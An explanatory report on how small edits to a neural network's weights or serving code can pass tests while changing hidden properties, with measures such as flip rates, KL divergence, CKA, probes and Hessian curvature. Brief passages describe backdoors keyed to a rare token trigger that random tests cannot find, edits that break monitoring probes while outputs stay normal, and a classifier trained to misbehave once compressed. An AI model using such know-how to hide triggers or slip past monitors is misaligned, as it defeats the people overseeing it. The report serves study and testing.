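# Sensitivity of neural network behaviour and hidden properties to small parameter changes

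## What a neutral change to a model is

A trained neural network consists of a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights, but the people who run the model often edit it afterwards. They may store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, which rounds every weight slightly, or they may patch the serving code and leave the weights alone. An edit is a *neutral change* if it leaves the model's behaviour on its tests unchanged, so that the model still passes them. The test results show how the edited model responds to the test inputs, but not how it responds to other inputs, whether it reaches its answers by the same computation, or how well it will keep working after the next edit.

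Tests can also miss a change that users notice. In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the code that picks each next word of its Claude models' answers. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the rewrite removed an old workaround, exposing a compiler bug that gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation users reported, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

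### Weights, layers and the code that runs them

The smallest useful example of a network has two layers. The first multiplies the input x, a list of numbers, by a table of weights W₁ to give a second list, h = W₁x. The second multiplies h by another table, W₂, to give the output, y = W₂h. The list h is the network's *representation* of the input, and its entries are the activations of the hidden layer. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works through this case exactly, because it is simple enough for algebra but still has many settings of the weights that give the same outputs. Practical networks have more layers, with a nonlinear step between them, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a language model, the last layer gives a raw score, or *logit*, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A formula turns the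 logits into probabilities, and the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

The inference engine, the program that runs the model for users, affects the output in ways that the weight file does not record. One is the order of arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, their sum is just over half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1.0 one at a time, each is rounded away and the total stays at 1.0. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

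An engine performs sums of this kind throughout the network, for many users at once. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the routines on the chip split up their sums differently depending on the batch size, so the same request can involve a different order of addition on each run. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which builds on work by Thinking Machines Lab, identifies varying batch size as the largest source of differing outputs for the same prompt.

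Whether such a difference changes the text depends on the *margin*, the gap between the highest logit and the next. In one pair of runs from Yuan and colleagues, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run. In the second, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, and the two answers diverged at that word. The text also depends on settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of a token, and the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. An operator can change either without changing the weight file.

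### How large an edit is

An edit to a model can be small in several senses. It may change only a few weights. It may move the weights a short distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It may have low rank, meaning that it can be built by adding together a few row-times-column patterns. Or it may change only a few of the bits in the stored file.

These measures disagree even for a single table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights. Each edit below moves the model by a distance of 1, or very nearly 1, before any rounding.

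| Edit | Weights touched | Distance | Rank | Bits changed, 16-bit storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to one weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | at most 16 |
| Add 0.001 to every weight | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | up to 16 million |
| Add or subtract 0.001 at random, every weight | 1,000,000 | 1 | almost certainly 1,000 | up to 16 million |
| Add 0.0316 to each weight on the diagonal | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | at most 16,000 |

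Real fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) produces the same disagreements. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same. Yet in the four models whose rank they report, the changes had over 99% of the highest possible rank, much like the last row of the table. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on written examples, left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. These percentages depend on the tolerance chosen, and the researchers treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. When they compared two versions of one fine-tuned model, 94.0% of the weights agreed at that tolerance and all agreed at 0.0001.

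An edit can also take very little data to describe yet change many weights. A popular method called LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + AB, where A and B are thin matrices, so that the change has low rank. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to 13 trained numbers, 26 bytes in all, which a fixed recipe expands into changes to whole weight matrices. Training them raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 76% to 91%. Someone with the recipe needs only those 26 bytes to reproduce the edit, but comparing the weight files from before and after could show differences almost everywhere in those matrices. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) re-examines the method and separates the number of trained parameters from the distance the weights move, by setting the training step so that versions with different numbers of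 trained parameters move through the space of weights at the same speed.

None of those edits was meant to be neutral, and the size of an edit, however measured, is a poor guide to whether it will be. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) reports a search in very small networks for weight changes that preserve the output on 24 chosen inputs. The typical change moved the weights by about 1.5%, and the outputs varied far less than under random changes of similar size. The search was unreliable, with two of five attempts for each type of network meeting all the numerical tolerances, but it shows that the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size.

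### Four grades of sameness

In the strongest sense, a model behaves as before only if the two versions are *functionally equivalent*, meaning they give the same output on every possible input. When there are too many possible inputs to test, showing this requires a proof. For example, a network with one weight in each of its two layers, 2 in the first and 3 in the second, computes y = 3(2x) = 6x. Changing the weights to 6 and 1 still gives y = 6x, although the hidden activation changes from 2x to 6x. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) makes the general point that a network's activations can change in every layer while its function stays exactly the same. Such proofs assume exact arithmetic, where reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the function. On a computer, reordering them can change the order in which numbers are added, and rounding can then change the output.

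A weaker claim is that the outputs match on every test input. Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 of the training pictures together formed an image of two elephants. They required every predicted label across the training set to stay the same. Labels can match while logits differ, so anyone making this claim has to state which output they compared. A language model that samples tokens produces different text from run to run even if its weights don't change, so *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities instead of generated text.

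Equal scores are an even weaker test of neutrality. Two versions of a model may each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly even though 100 answers have flipped, 50 from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right.

The weakest claim of neutrality is that a statistical test finds no difference between the two versions. Suppose each version answers its own random sample of 1,000 questions with an accuracy near 90%. At the usual 5% significance level, the gap must reach about 2.6 percentage points to count as significant. A version with 880 right answers would therefore pass as no different from one with 900, and this may be due more to the small number of questions than to the edit being harmless.

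"Neutral" can refer to any of these grades, and it always means neutral relative to some tests. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make answers shorter. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions in the evaluations the company ran. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction. The edit was neutral only relative to the first set of tests. A test can also be too strict. If it requires logits to be identical to the last bit, an unedited model on a busy server may fail a comparison with itself.

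The term "neutral" comes from biology. In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968), Kimura calculated that mammals had accumulated genetic substitutions so fast that many of the mutations must be neutral, meaning that they make no difference to natural selection. Whether a mutation is neutral depends on the environment, and *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* notes that neutral variation can help organisms adapt when selection changes. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2018, first circulated in 2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues applied the term to computer programs, where a neutral mutation is a random edit that doesn't change the program's behaviour on its test suite.

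### Three kinds of hidden property

A model's *apparent behaviour* is what it does on the inputs where people have tested or observed it. A *hidden property* is a fact about the model that those tests and observations do not show.

Some hidden properties concern a model's internal structure, which matters to anyone who reads its activations and not only its answers. In simulations of linear networks, Braun and colleagues trained a decoder to read a network's representation, then let the weights drift without changing the network's output. The decoder's performance fell rapidly.

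Others concern the response to untested inputs. If some pixel is black in every test picture, the weights that connect it to the first layer always multiply zero, and an editor can set them to anything without affecting the test results. A picture with a bright spot at that pixel may then get a quite different answer. Tests of serving code can miss faults in the same way. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change that was meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn. Anthropic reports that the change passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and that the fault appeared only in those resumed sessions. That fault was accidental, but an adversary can also plant a response to special inputs, which is known as a backdoor.

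The remaining kind is the response to later edits. The two one-weight-per-layer networks above give the same output for every input in exact arithmetic, but they respond differently to small changes in their weights. A small nudge to the first weight shifts the output in proportion to the second weight, and a small nudge to the second shifts it in proportion to the first. Under independent random nudges of equal size to both weights, the average squared error therefore grows with the sum of the squared weights, which is 2² + 3² = 13 for the first network and 6² + 1² = 37 for the second. By this measure, the second network is nearly three times as sensitive to the next edit.

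A network can change in one of these respects and not in another. Braun and colleagues took ReLU networks trained on MNIST and rewrote their weights in several ways that preserved the output on the data. Altering only the weights on unused input directions made the networks more sensitive to noise in the images, but not to noise in the weights. When they instead rescaled neurons, duplicated them or added idle ones, noise in the weights raised the error faster than in the original networks, to varying degrees, while sensitivity to image noise did not increase. With almost no noise of either kind, none of the rewritten networks did worse on the test set than the originals.

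## How sameness of behaviour and change inside a model are measured

The simplest way to compare a model before and after an edit is to give both versions the same test and subtract one score from the other. On a test of n questions, let g be the number of answers that go from wrong to right, and l the number that go from right to wrong. The difference in score is

(g − l) / n

so gains and losses cancel. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and after an edit 40 of those answers are wrong and 40 of the others are right. Accuracy is still 80%. A longer test would not help, since it would find more of both. The *flip rate* adds the two numbers instead:

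(g + l) / n

In this example it is 8%.

Such cancelling is common. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed flips as a measure for compressed language models. They found that wrong answers were more likely to change than right ones, because a model's two leading options tend to be closer in probability when its answer is wrong. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, compared a model with its 4-bit copy on 31,275 questions. The total number of right answers changed by only six, although 436 answers got worse. Perplexity, a standard score based on the average log-probability a model gives to the words of a test text, has the same weakness, since a higher probability for one word can offset a lower one for another.

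Papers differ in what they count as a flip. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including these would have raised their multiple-choice figures by roughly 20% to 40%. Blagojevich and Sunderland count every change in the chosen option. Their measure, the *changed-answer rate*, can be calculated without an answer key. Neither measure captures shifts in probability that leave the top option in place, or how much a changed answer matters.

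### Differences between output probabilities

A language model's next-token probabilities can shift long before an answer changes. Write p(v) for the probability that the original model gives to token v, and q(v) for the edited model's. The *total variation distance* is

TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

summed over all tokens. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two versions give to any set of tokens. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is

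KL = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))

It is zero only when the two distributions match, it has no upper limit, and swapping p and q usually changes its value. Because it depends on ratios, it becomes large when the edited model assigns a tiny probability to a token that was likely before.

The two can disagree about which change is larger, as in this example with three possible tokens.

| Case | Original probabilities | Edited probabilities | TV | KL | Top token |
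|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.46, 0.49, 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0034 | changes |
| Clear favourite | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.91, 0.08, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0131 | stays |

KL is nearly four times as large in the case where the top token stays the same.

Felicio (2026) proves in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that the top token can change only if TV at that position is at least half the gap between the original model's two highest probabilities. For another token to become the most likely, the top token's loss in probability and the other token's gain must together cover the gap, and neither can exceed TV. In the close call, half the gap is 0.025, so a TV of 0.04 is large enough for the top token to change. The clear favourite could be replaced only at a TV of 0.455 or more.

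That proof would allow far more changes than Felicio found in practice. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, she divided the share of top tokens that changed by the average TV. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29, so for these edits an average TV of 0.04 means about 4% of top tokens change. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, found an exception in a small model that picks one of several named options. The median ratio was 0.92 when they rounded the model's weights, but TV did not track the changed answers when they deleted layers.

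KL is harder to translate into changed answers. For small edits it grows with the square of the shift in the logits, and reports usually average it over a whole text. Two 100-token texts both average 0.01 if one has a KL of 0.01 at every position and the other has a KL of 1 at a single position and zero elsewhere. In the first text, any token whose top two candidates were nearly tied may change, but in the second only one token can. Felicio compared pairs of copies, drawn from different models and texts, whose changed-token rates differed by at least 10%. KL was lower for the copy with more changes in 10.8% of the pairs, and TV was lower for that copy in 1.3%. For copies of one model on one text, KL ordered only 0.2% of pairs incorrectly.

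Felicio's measurements feed both versions the same text up to each position, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves out how one changed token affects everything the model writes afterwards. The distances also don't show whether a change is for the worse. At the same KL and nearly the same changed-token rate, one method of removing weights lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 33.3 points, while another raised it by 4.8 points. Both distances require the model's probabilities, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

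### The fraction of random edits that are neutral

The measures above describe a single edit. To measure how well a model tolerates edits in general, an experimenter can make k random edits, each to a fresh copy of the model, and count the m copies that still pass the tests. The fraction m/k estimates the chance that another random edit will be neutral. For computer programs, Schulte and colleagues call this fraction *mutational robustness*.

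The fraction of neutral edits can reveal a difference between two networks whose outputs are identical. The networks with weights 2 and 3 and with weights 6 and 1 both compute y = 6x. Suppose each edit adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight, and is neutral if the output for x = 1 stays within 0.05 of 6. About 83% of edits to the first network are then neutral, compared with 59% for the second. The fraction also depends on the test, since with a tolerance of 0.2, more than 99% of edits to either network are neutral. A reported fraction is therefore hard to interpret without the size and kind of the edits and the tests they had to pass. Because it is an average over random edits, it is also a poor guide to the effect of an edit chosen to do damage.

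Random edits are also useful as a control. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested whether disagreement between a small model and a more coarsely rounded copy could predict which of the model's answers were wrong. They also made copies with random noise of the same average size as the rounding errors. Disagreement with the noisy copies predicted wrong answers about as well, so they found no evidence that the signal was specific to rounding.

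### How much a passed test proves

Suppose an edit alters the output on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same pool. Each test misses the change with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each test has a probability p = 0.001 of revealing a change, a tester who runs 1,000 independent tests will miss the change 37% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the tester needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) tests, which is about 3/p, or 3,000.

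If p is one in a billion, the same formula gives about 3 billion tests, which would take most of a year at 100 tests a second. A million tests would have a 0.1% chance of finding the change. Yet a service that answered a billion similar requests a day would give an altered answer about once a day.

The calculation also works in reverse, giving an upper limit on the rate of change when no changes are observed. When Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted one of their servers, none of 2,400 answers changed, but their 95% interval for the true rate still reaches 0.15%, or 1,500 answers per million.

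These measurements assume that the test inputs resemble the ones the model will receive in use. Khan and Tiwari stored their model in a 16-bit format and compared its answers with those it gave at full precision. The answers changed on 0.2% of questions similar to its training data and on 2.2% of questions from public benchmarks. A tester who used only questions similar to the training data would have underestimated the rate on the benchmarks more than tenfold, no matter how many questions the test contained.

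Random tests are even less informative about inputs chosen by someone who knows what the edit did. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A random string of ten tokens has about a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of matching it, so no feasible number of random tests would find it. Someone who knows the sequence can trigger the misbehaviour on the first attempt, and the altered fraction is 1 across the prompts in which they include it.

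### Comparing representations

An investigator with white-box access can also look for changes that the outputs do not show. The usual method is to give both versions the same N inputs and record the activations of the D neurons in one layer. This produces a table R with N rows and D columns for the original model, and a table R′ for the edited one. Subtracting one table from the other would exaggerate some differences, since merely reordering the neurons changes the table without changing what the network computes. Many measures therefore compare how the inputs relate to one another. The *representational similarity matrix*, or RSM, is

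S = R Rᵀ

where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged. Its entry Sᵢⱼ multiplies the activations for input i by those for input j, neuron by neuron, and adds up the products. In representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, researchers correlate the entries of two such matrices.

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for comparing networks, first subtracts each neuron's average activation over the inputs. It then computes S and S′ and scores their agreement as

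CKA = Σ SᵢⱼS′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ Sᵢⱼ² × Σ S′ᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the two matrices are proportional and close to 0 if they have little in common.

CKA ignores rotation by construction. Rotating the activations replaces R with RQ, where Q is a matrix for which QQᵀ is the identity. Then (RQ)(RQ)ᵀ = RQQᵀRᵀ = RRᵀ, so the matrix S does not change. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists which changes each of some thirty measures ignores. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), one of the older measures, finds the weighted sums of neurons in the two versions that correlate most strongly, and it ignores every invertible linear mixing of the neurons. The table shows how several measures respond to such changes, and how linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the activations) respond.

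| Measure | Rotate or reorder neurons | Multiply all activations by one positive number | Add the same vector for every input | Other invertible linear mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries of R Rᵀ | same | can change | can change | can change |
| CKA | same | same | same | can change |
| CCA | same | same | same | same |
| Linear probe, left as it was | can change | can change | can change | can change |
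| Linear probe, retrained | same | same | same | same |

Whether a measure should ignore a change depends on the question. Changing the weights from 2 and 3 to 6 and 1 triples the hidden activation but leaves CKA at 1. This is appropriate for checking whether the layer still distinguishes the same inputs, but CKA does not detect that the edited network is much less tolerant of noise in its weights. Klabunde and colleagues warn against applying such measures to a network's outputs, where column order matters. If an edit swapped two output columns so that a classifier called every cat a dog and every dog a cat, CKA would still be 1.

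### When similarity scores mislead

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes how the standard CKA score approaches 1, even for unrelated random activations, as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of inputs. CKA compares two matrices of products between inputs' activations. With many neurons and few inputs, each input's product with itself is much larger than its products with the others, so both matrices are nearly diagonal and look alike. For independent random activations with D neurons and N inputs, the score is roughly D / (D + N). With 4,096 neurons, that is 0.98 for 100 inputs and 0.29 for 10,000.

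A corrected version of CKA removes this bias. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes another remedy, which is to repeatedly shuffle one network's inputs so that its rows no longer match the other's, and recompute the score each time. Any score no higher than the top of the range that shuffling produces then counts as zero, and a perfect match still scores 1. In the example with 100 inputs, shuffling would also give scores near 0.98, so the original score would not be evidence that the networks are similar. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that recording only some of a layer's neurons causes other distortions.

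CKA can also be low when almost nothing has changed. If the activations for 1,000 inputs spread equally in ten directions, moving the activations for one input very far from the rest lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.003, because that input then dominates the changed activation matrix. If movement in that direction does not affect the next layer, the network's output does not change either. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* cites work in which targeted changes of this general kind raised or lowered CKA at will without changing the network's behaviour.

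Braun and colleagues found similar problems with other measures. As the weights of their linear networks drifted without changing the output, the correlation between two networks' representational similarity matrices rose and fell unpredictably, unless the weights met extra conditions that kept them or the activations small. This happened whether the two networks computed the same function or different ones. They also used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's, a common test of similarity in neuroscience. How well this worked depended mainly on which of those conditions the networks met, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

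Even without such distortions, a CKA of, say, 0.9 is hard to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that the values have no intuitive meaning. Its alternative is model stitching, which joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another and tests how well the combination works. The paper finds that CKA can deviate considerably from the stitching results. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ in some layer, unless the last layer accounts for the whole difference, but that different representations do not imply different outputs.

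### Whether a probe still works

A *probe* is a simple classifier that detects some property of the input from a network's activations. A linear probe computes a·h + b, where h is the list of activations, a is a learned list of weights and b is a learned number, and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive. An investigator can test the original probe on the edited network to see whether it still works, or retrain it first to see whether a probe can still learn to detect the property.

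In the first of the two small networks, the hidden activation is 2x, so a probe trained to tell whether x is above 0.5 learns an activation threshold of 1. In the second network the activation is 6x, so the same probe outputs "above 0.5" for any x greater than 1/6 and is wrong for every value between 1/6 and 1/2. The network's output and CKA are unchanged. Retraining the probe moves its threshold to 3 and removes the errors.

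The first test matters to anyone who relies on a probe to monitor a model, because an edit can break the probe while the model still works normally. The second shows whether a simple classifier can still read the information from the activations. The first test can miss large changes, because the old probe's output, a·h + b, depends only on the activations' component along the direction a. An edit that moves the activations at right angles to a leaves that output unchanged. In the second test, a retrained probe can succeed by reading information that the network doesn't use.

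### Comparing the unedited model with itself

To interpret any of these figures, a tester must know how much two runs of the unedited model differ. The difference can be large if the model samples its answers. Suppose it gets each question right with probability 0.8, independently on every run. Its accuracy will be near 80% each time, but the expected flip rate between two runs is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If the tester edits the model and finds a flip rate of 32%, the edit may have had no effect.

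Always choosing the top option removes this source of variation, but differences in arithmetic remain. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured their effect on two models that pick from fixed options, using the same 2,400 questions each time. Restarting the server, or changing the inference engine, the batch size or one of the numerical routines, changed between 0 and 0.92% of the answers. They then judged each compressed copy by how far its share of changed answers exceeded these rates. An 8-bit copy of the larger model answered 25 questions differently from the original, but restarting a server that ran a 4-bit copy, with identical settings, changed 22 of that copy's answers. The difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from zero.

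The baseline varies between systems. When Khan and Tiwari reran their full-precision model with other batch sizes or with the questions in a different order, none of its 2,294 answers changed. The baseline can also vary within a system, so a single pair of runs may not be enough to establish it. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 4-bit copy of their larger model three times with the same settings, and from 4 to 22 answers differed, depending on which two runs they compared.

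## Theory: why many weight changes leave the output the same

A network has thousands or billions of weights, but a test set checks a limited number of outputs, so many settings of the weights can pass the same tests. Some weight changes leave the output the same on every possible input because one layer cancels the effect of a change in another. Others leave only the test results the same, either because the test inputs never exercise the changed weights or because the output moves too little to change the answer.

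### Exact symmetries

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron has a row of incoming weights in W₁ and a column of outgoing weights in W₂. Swapping two rows of W₁ and the matching columns of W₂ switches the positions of two neurons. Each output is still a sum of the same products, so the function stays the same, whatever the nonlinear step. The neurons in a layer of 1,024 can be ordered in about 10²⁶⁴⁰ ways. Moving from one ordering to another usually takes a large edit, since each swapped weight takes on the value of a different one.

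ReLU networks also allow neutral edits as small as the editor likes. For any α > 0,

(1/α) · ReLU(αz) = ReLU(z)

where z is the neuron's total input. An editor can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights by α and divide its outgoing weights by α. The neuron's activation changes by the factor α, but the next layer receives the same contribution as before. If α is a power of two, the outputs match to the last bit in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, as long as no number becomes too large or too small for the format. Other factors introduce rounding errors. The rule fails for curved activation functions such as the sigmoid, for which doubling the input does not double the output.

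Even more weight changes leave the output the same when no nonlinear step separates two weight matrices. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged, so an editor can rotate, stretch and mix the hidden activations without affecting the output. Language models contain such pairs in their attention layers, which move information between tokens. In the standard design, each attention head multiplies by a value matrix, takes a weighted average over tokens and multiplies by an output matrix, with no nonlinear step applied to the values in between.

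The last layer also has a symmetry, which Opazo (2026) considers in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*. Adding the same list of numbers to every row of the last table of weights shifts all the logits for a given input by the same amount. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits. A test would therefore miss this edit if it compared only probabilities rather than logits.

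### Input directions missing from the data

Many more edits are neutral only for the inputs in the test set. In the simplest case, a pixel is black (0) in every test picture, so changing the weights that multiply it doesn't affect the test outputs. Edits can also be neutral when every input varies. Suppose a network computes y = ax₁ + bx₂, and x₁ equals x₂ in every test input. The test outputs then depend only on the sum a + b, so a = 3 and b = 3 give the same test outputs as a = 103 and b = −97. On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first pair of weights gives 3 and the second gives 103.

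The number of unused directions depends on the test set. If each input has 4,096 features, a thousand inputs span at most 1,000 dimensions. That leaves at least 3,096 directions in which an editor can change the incoming weights of every first-layer neuron without affecting any of the outputs. The same argument applies to deeper layers, with activations in place of inputs. A more varied test set leaves fewer such directions, but no test of outputs can detect changes that follow an exact symmetry, because they preserve the output for every input.

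### Low curvature

Most small edits do change the outputs slightly. How much harm they do depends on the shape of the loss, the measure of average error that training reduces. Write θ for the list of all the weights and δ for a small change to it. To second order,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, or how those slopes change as the weights change.

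Suppose the entries of δ are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². The gradient term then averages to zero. The last term is half the sum of all the products Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ, and δᵢδⱼ averages σ² if i = j and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal of H contributes. The expected rise in the loss is

E[L(θ + δ)] − L(θ) ≈ ½σ² Σ Hᵢᵢ = ½σ² tr(H)

The trace, tr(H), also equals the sum of the eigenvalues of H, which are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions.

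Suppose the network with one weight in each layer, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, has loss ½(w₂w₁ − 6)², which is half the squared error at x = 1. The second derivatives are 9 for w₁, 4 for w₂ and 6 for the mixed derivative, so the matrix of second derivatives has eigenvalues 13 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which w₁ grows and w₂ shrinks in proportion, as in the scaling symmetry. With σ = 0.1, the formula predicts a rise in loss of ½ × 0.01 × 13 = 0.065, and the exact rise is 0.06505.

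The formula also explains why random edits can do much less damage than chosen ones of the same size. A random edit of length r, spread over n weights, has σ² = r²/n, so its expected effect is ½r² times the average eigenvalue. An edit of the same length in the steepest direction has an effect of ½r² times the largest eigenvalue. Suppose a network with a million weights has ten eigenvalues of 100, with the rest zero. An edit of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the steepest direction, but by only 0.000005 on average in a random one.

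Measured Hessians have roughly this shape. Because a model with n weights has a Hessian with n² entries, researchers estimate the distribution of its eigenvalues from its products with random vectors instead of writing it out. Computing these products takes little more than computing gradients. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, tested this method on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough for an exact calculation, and the estimate closely matched the exact result. They cite earlier work on small two-layer classifiers, in which almost all eigenvalues lay near zero and the number of large outliers was roughly one less than the number of classes. They found many but not all of the same features in image networks with more than ten million weights. Large negative eigenvalues, which mark directions where the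 loss curves downwards, dominated before training and disappeared within the first 1% of training steps. The outliers were almost absent in networks with batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training.

Scaling symmetries explain only a small part of this flatness. A ReLU network with 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 813,056 weights, and scaling accounts for at least 1,024 flat directions, or about 0.1% of the total. Each input direction missing from the data adds another 1,024 flat directions.

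Evidence on large language models is recent. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, stated that no public work had reported the full spectrum of a model with more than 7 billion parameters, and estimated hundreds of the leading eigenvalues of a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, extended such estimates to open models with up to 100 billion parameters. Their method compares gradients at two nearby settings of the weights, so it measures curvature averaged over a short interval. They also tested a common shortcut that ignores interactions between blocks of weights, such as layers, and found that its errors could be as large as the curvature itself. In the small network, ignoring the interaction between the two layers leaves the trace at 13 but changes the eigenvalues from 13 and 0 to 9 and 4, so the neutral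 direction is no longer detected.

The average loss can also stay nearly constant while the losses on individual examples change, much as a score can stay the same when individual predictions flip. Opazo gives the example of a training set with three identical inputs, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The average loss is lowest when the network gives class 1 a probability of two thirds, where the gradients of the three examples cancel although none is zero. Widening the gap between the logits by 0.03 from there lowers the loss by about 0.01 on each example labelled 1 and raises it by about 0.02 on the example labelled 0, but changes the average by only 0.0001.

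A published certificate of robustness to input changes did not account for this. It limited the rise in the loss on each example using curvature alone, on the grounds that the average gradient was zero. In a case Opazo constructed, a 1% change in the input raises the loss on one example by more than 210 times the certified limit. The problem also appeared in five trained image networks. When Opazo changed the last hidden activations by up to 0.3% of their length in the steepest direction, the loss rose by more than the curvature term for every network and image.

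### Margins and the smallest edit that changes an answer

If the output is a choice between options, a small shift in the logits may not change the choice. Let m be the margin between the two highest logits. If every logit moves by less than m/2, the same option stays on top, because another option can only catch up if the fall in the top logit and the rise in its own add up to at least m. Felicio's condition on total variation distance holds for the same reason.

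Turning this into a limit on the weights requires knowing how fast the logits can move as the weights change. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, use the Lipschitz constant K, an upper limit on how far the list of logits moves per unit of distance in the weights. An edit Δθ moves the logits by at most K‖Δθ‖, where ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the edit, and it changes the gap between any two of them by at most √2 times as much. An edit that changes a correct answer must therefore satisfy

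m ≤ √2 K ‖Δθ‖

and any edit shorter than m/(√2K) leaves that answer alone.

They also derive the smallest possible edit to a single layer, assuming that the later layers are invertible near the current activations. For one input, let z be the list of activations entering the layer, and let d be the change in the layer's output that would produce the new logits. The smallest edit is

ΔW = d zᵀ / ‖z‖²

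and its length is ‖d‖/‖z‖. Large activations therefore make a layer easier to disturb. The edit has rank one, and an edit that alters the outputs for k inputs needs a rank of at most k.

In the last layer, the smallest edit that produces a tie lowers the top logit by m/2 and raises the runner-up by m/2, so the logit change d has length ‖d‖ = m/√2. With a margin of 2 and activations of length 10, a weight edit of length 0.14 is enough. Random noise of the same total length, spread over a last layer of 50,000 by 4,000 weights, would typically change the gap by only about 0.00014. This is smaller than the targeted edit's change of 2 by a factor equal to the square root of the number of weights.

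The single-layer formula held in a small five-layer network. For one input, the smallest edit that could change the answer ranged from 0.10 in the fourth layer to 0.42 in the first. When Evans and Tanner trained one layer at a time to change that answer, they never succeeded with a smaller edit.

The Lipschitz bound is looser. The researchers trained an image classifier to misbehave once compressed, then set a growing share of its weights to zero. For one image with a margin of 2.55, the bound ruled out a change of answer with 10% of the weights removed. The answer changed at 17%, where the bound allowed the margin to move by almost 73. They also estimated K from the local slope at one setting of the weights, but a strict guarantee needs a limit that holds over the whole path of the edit.

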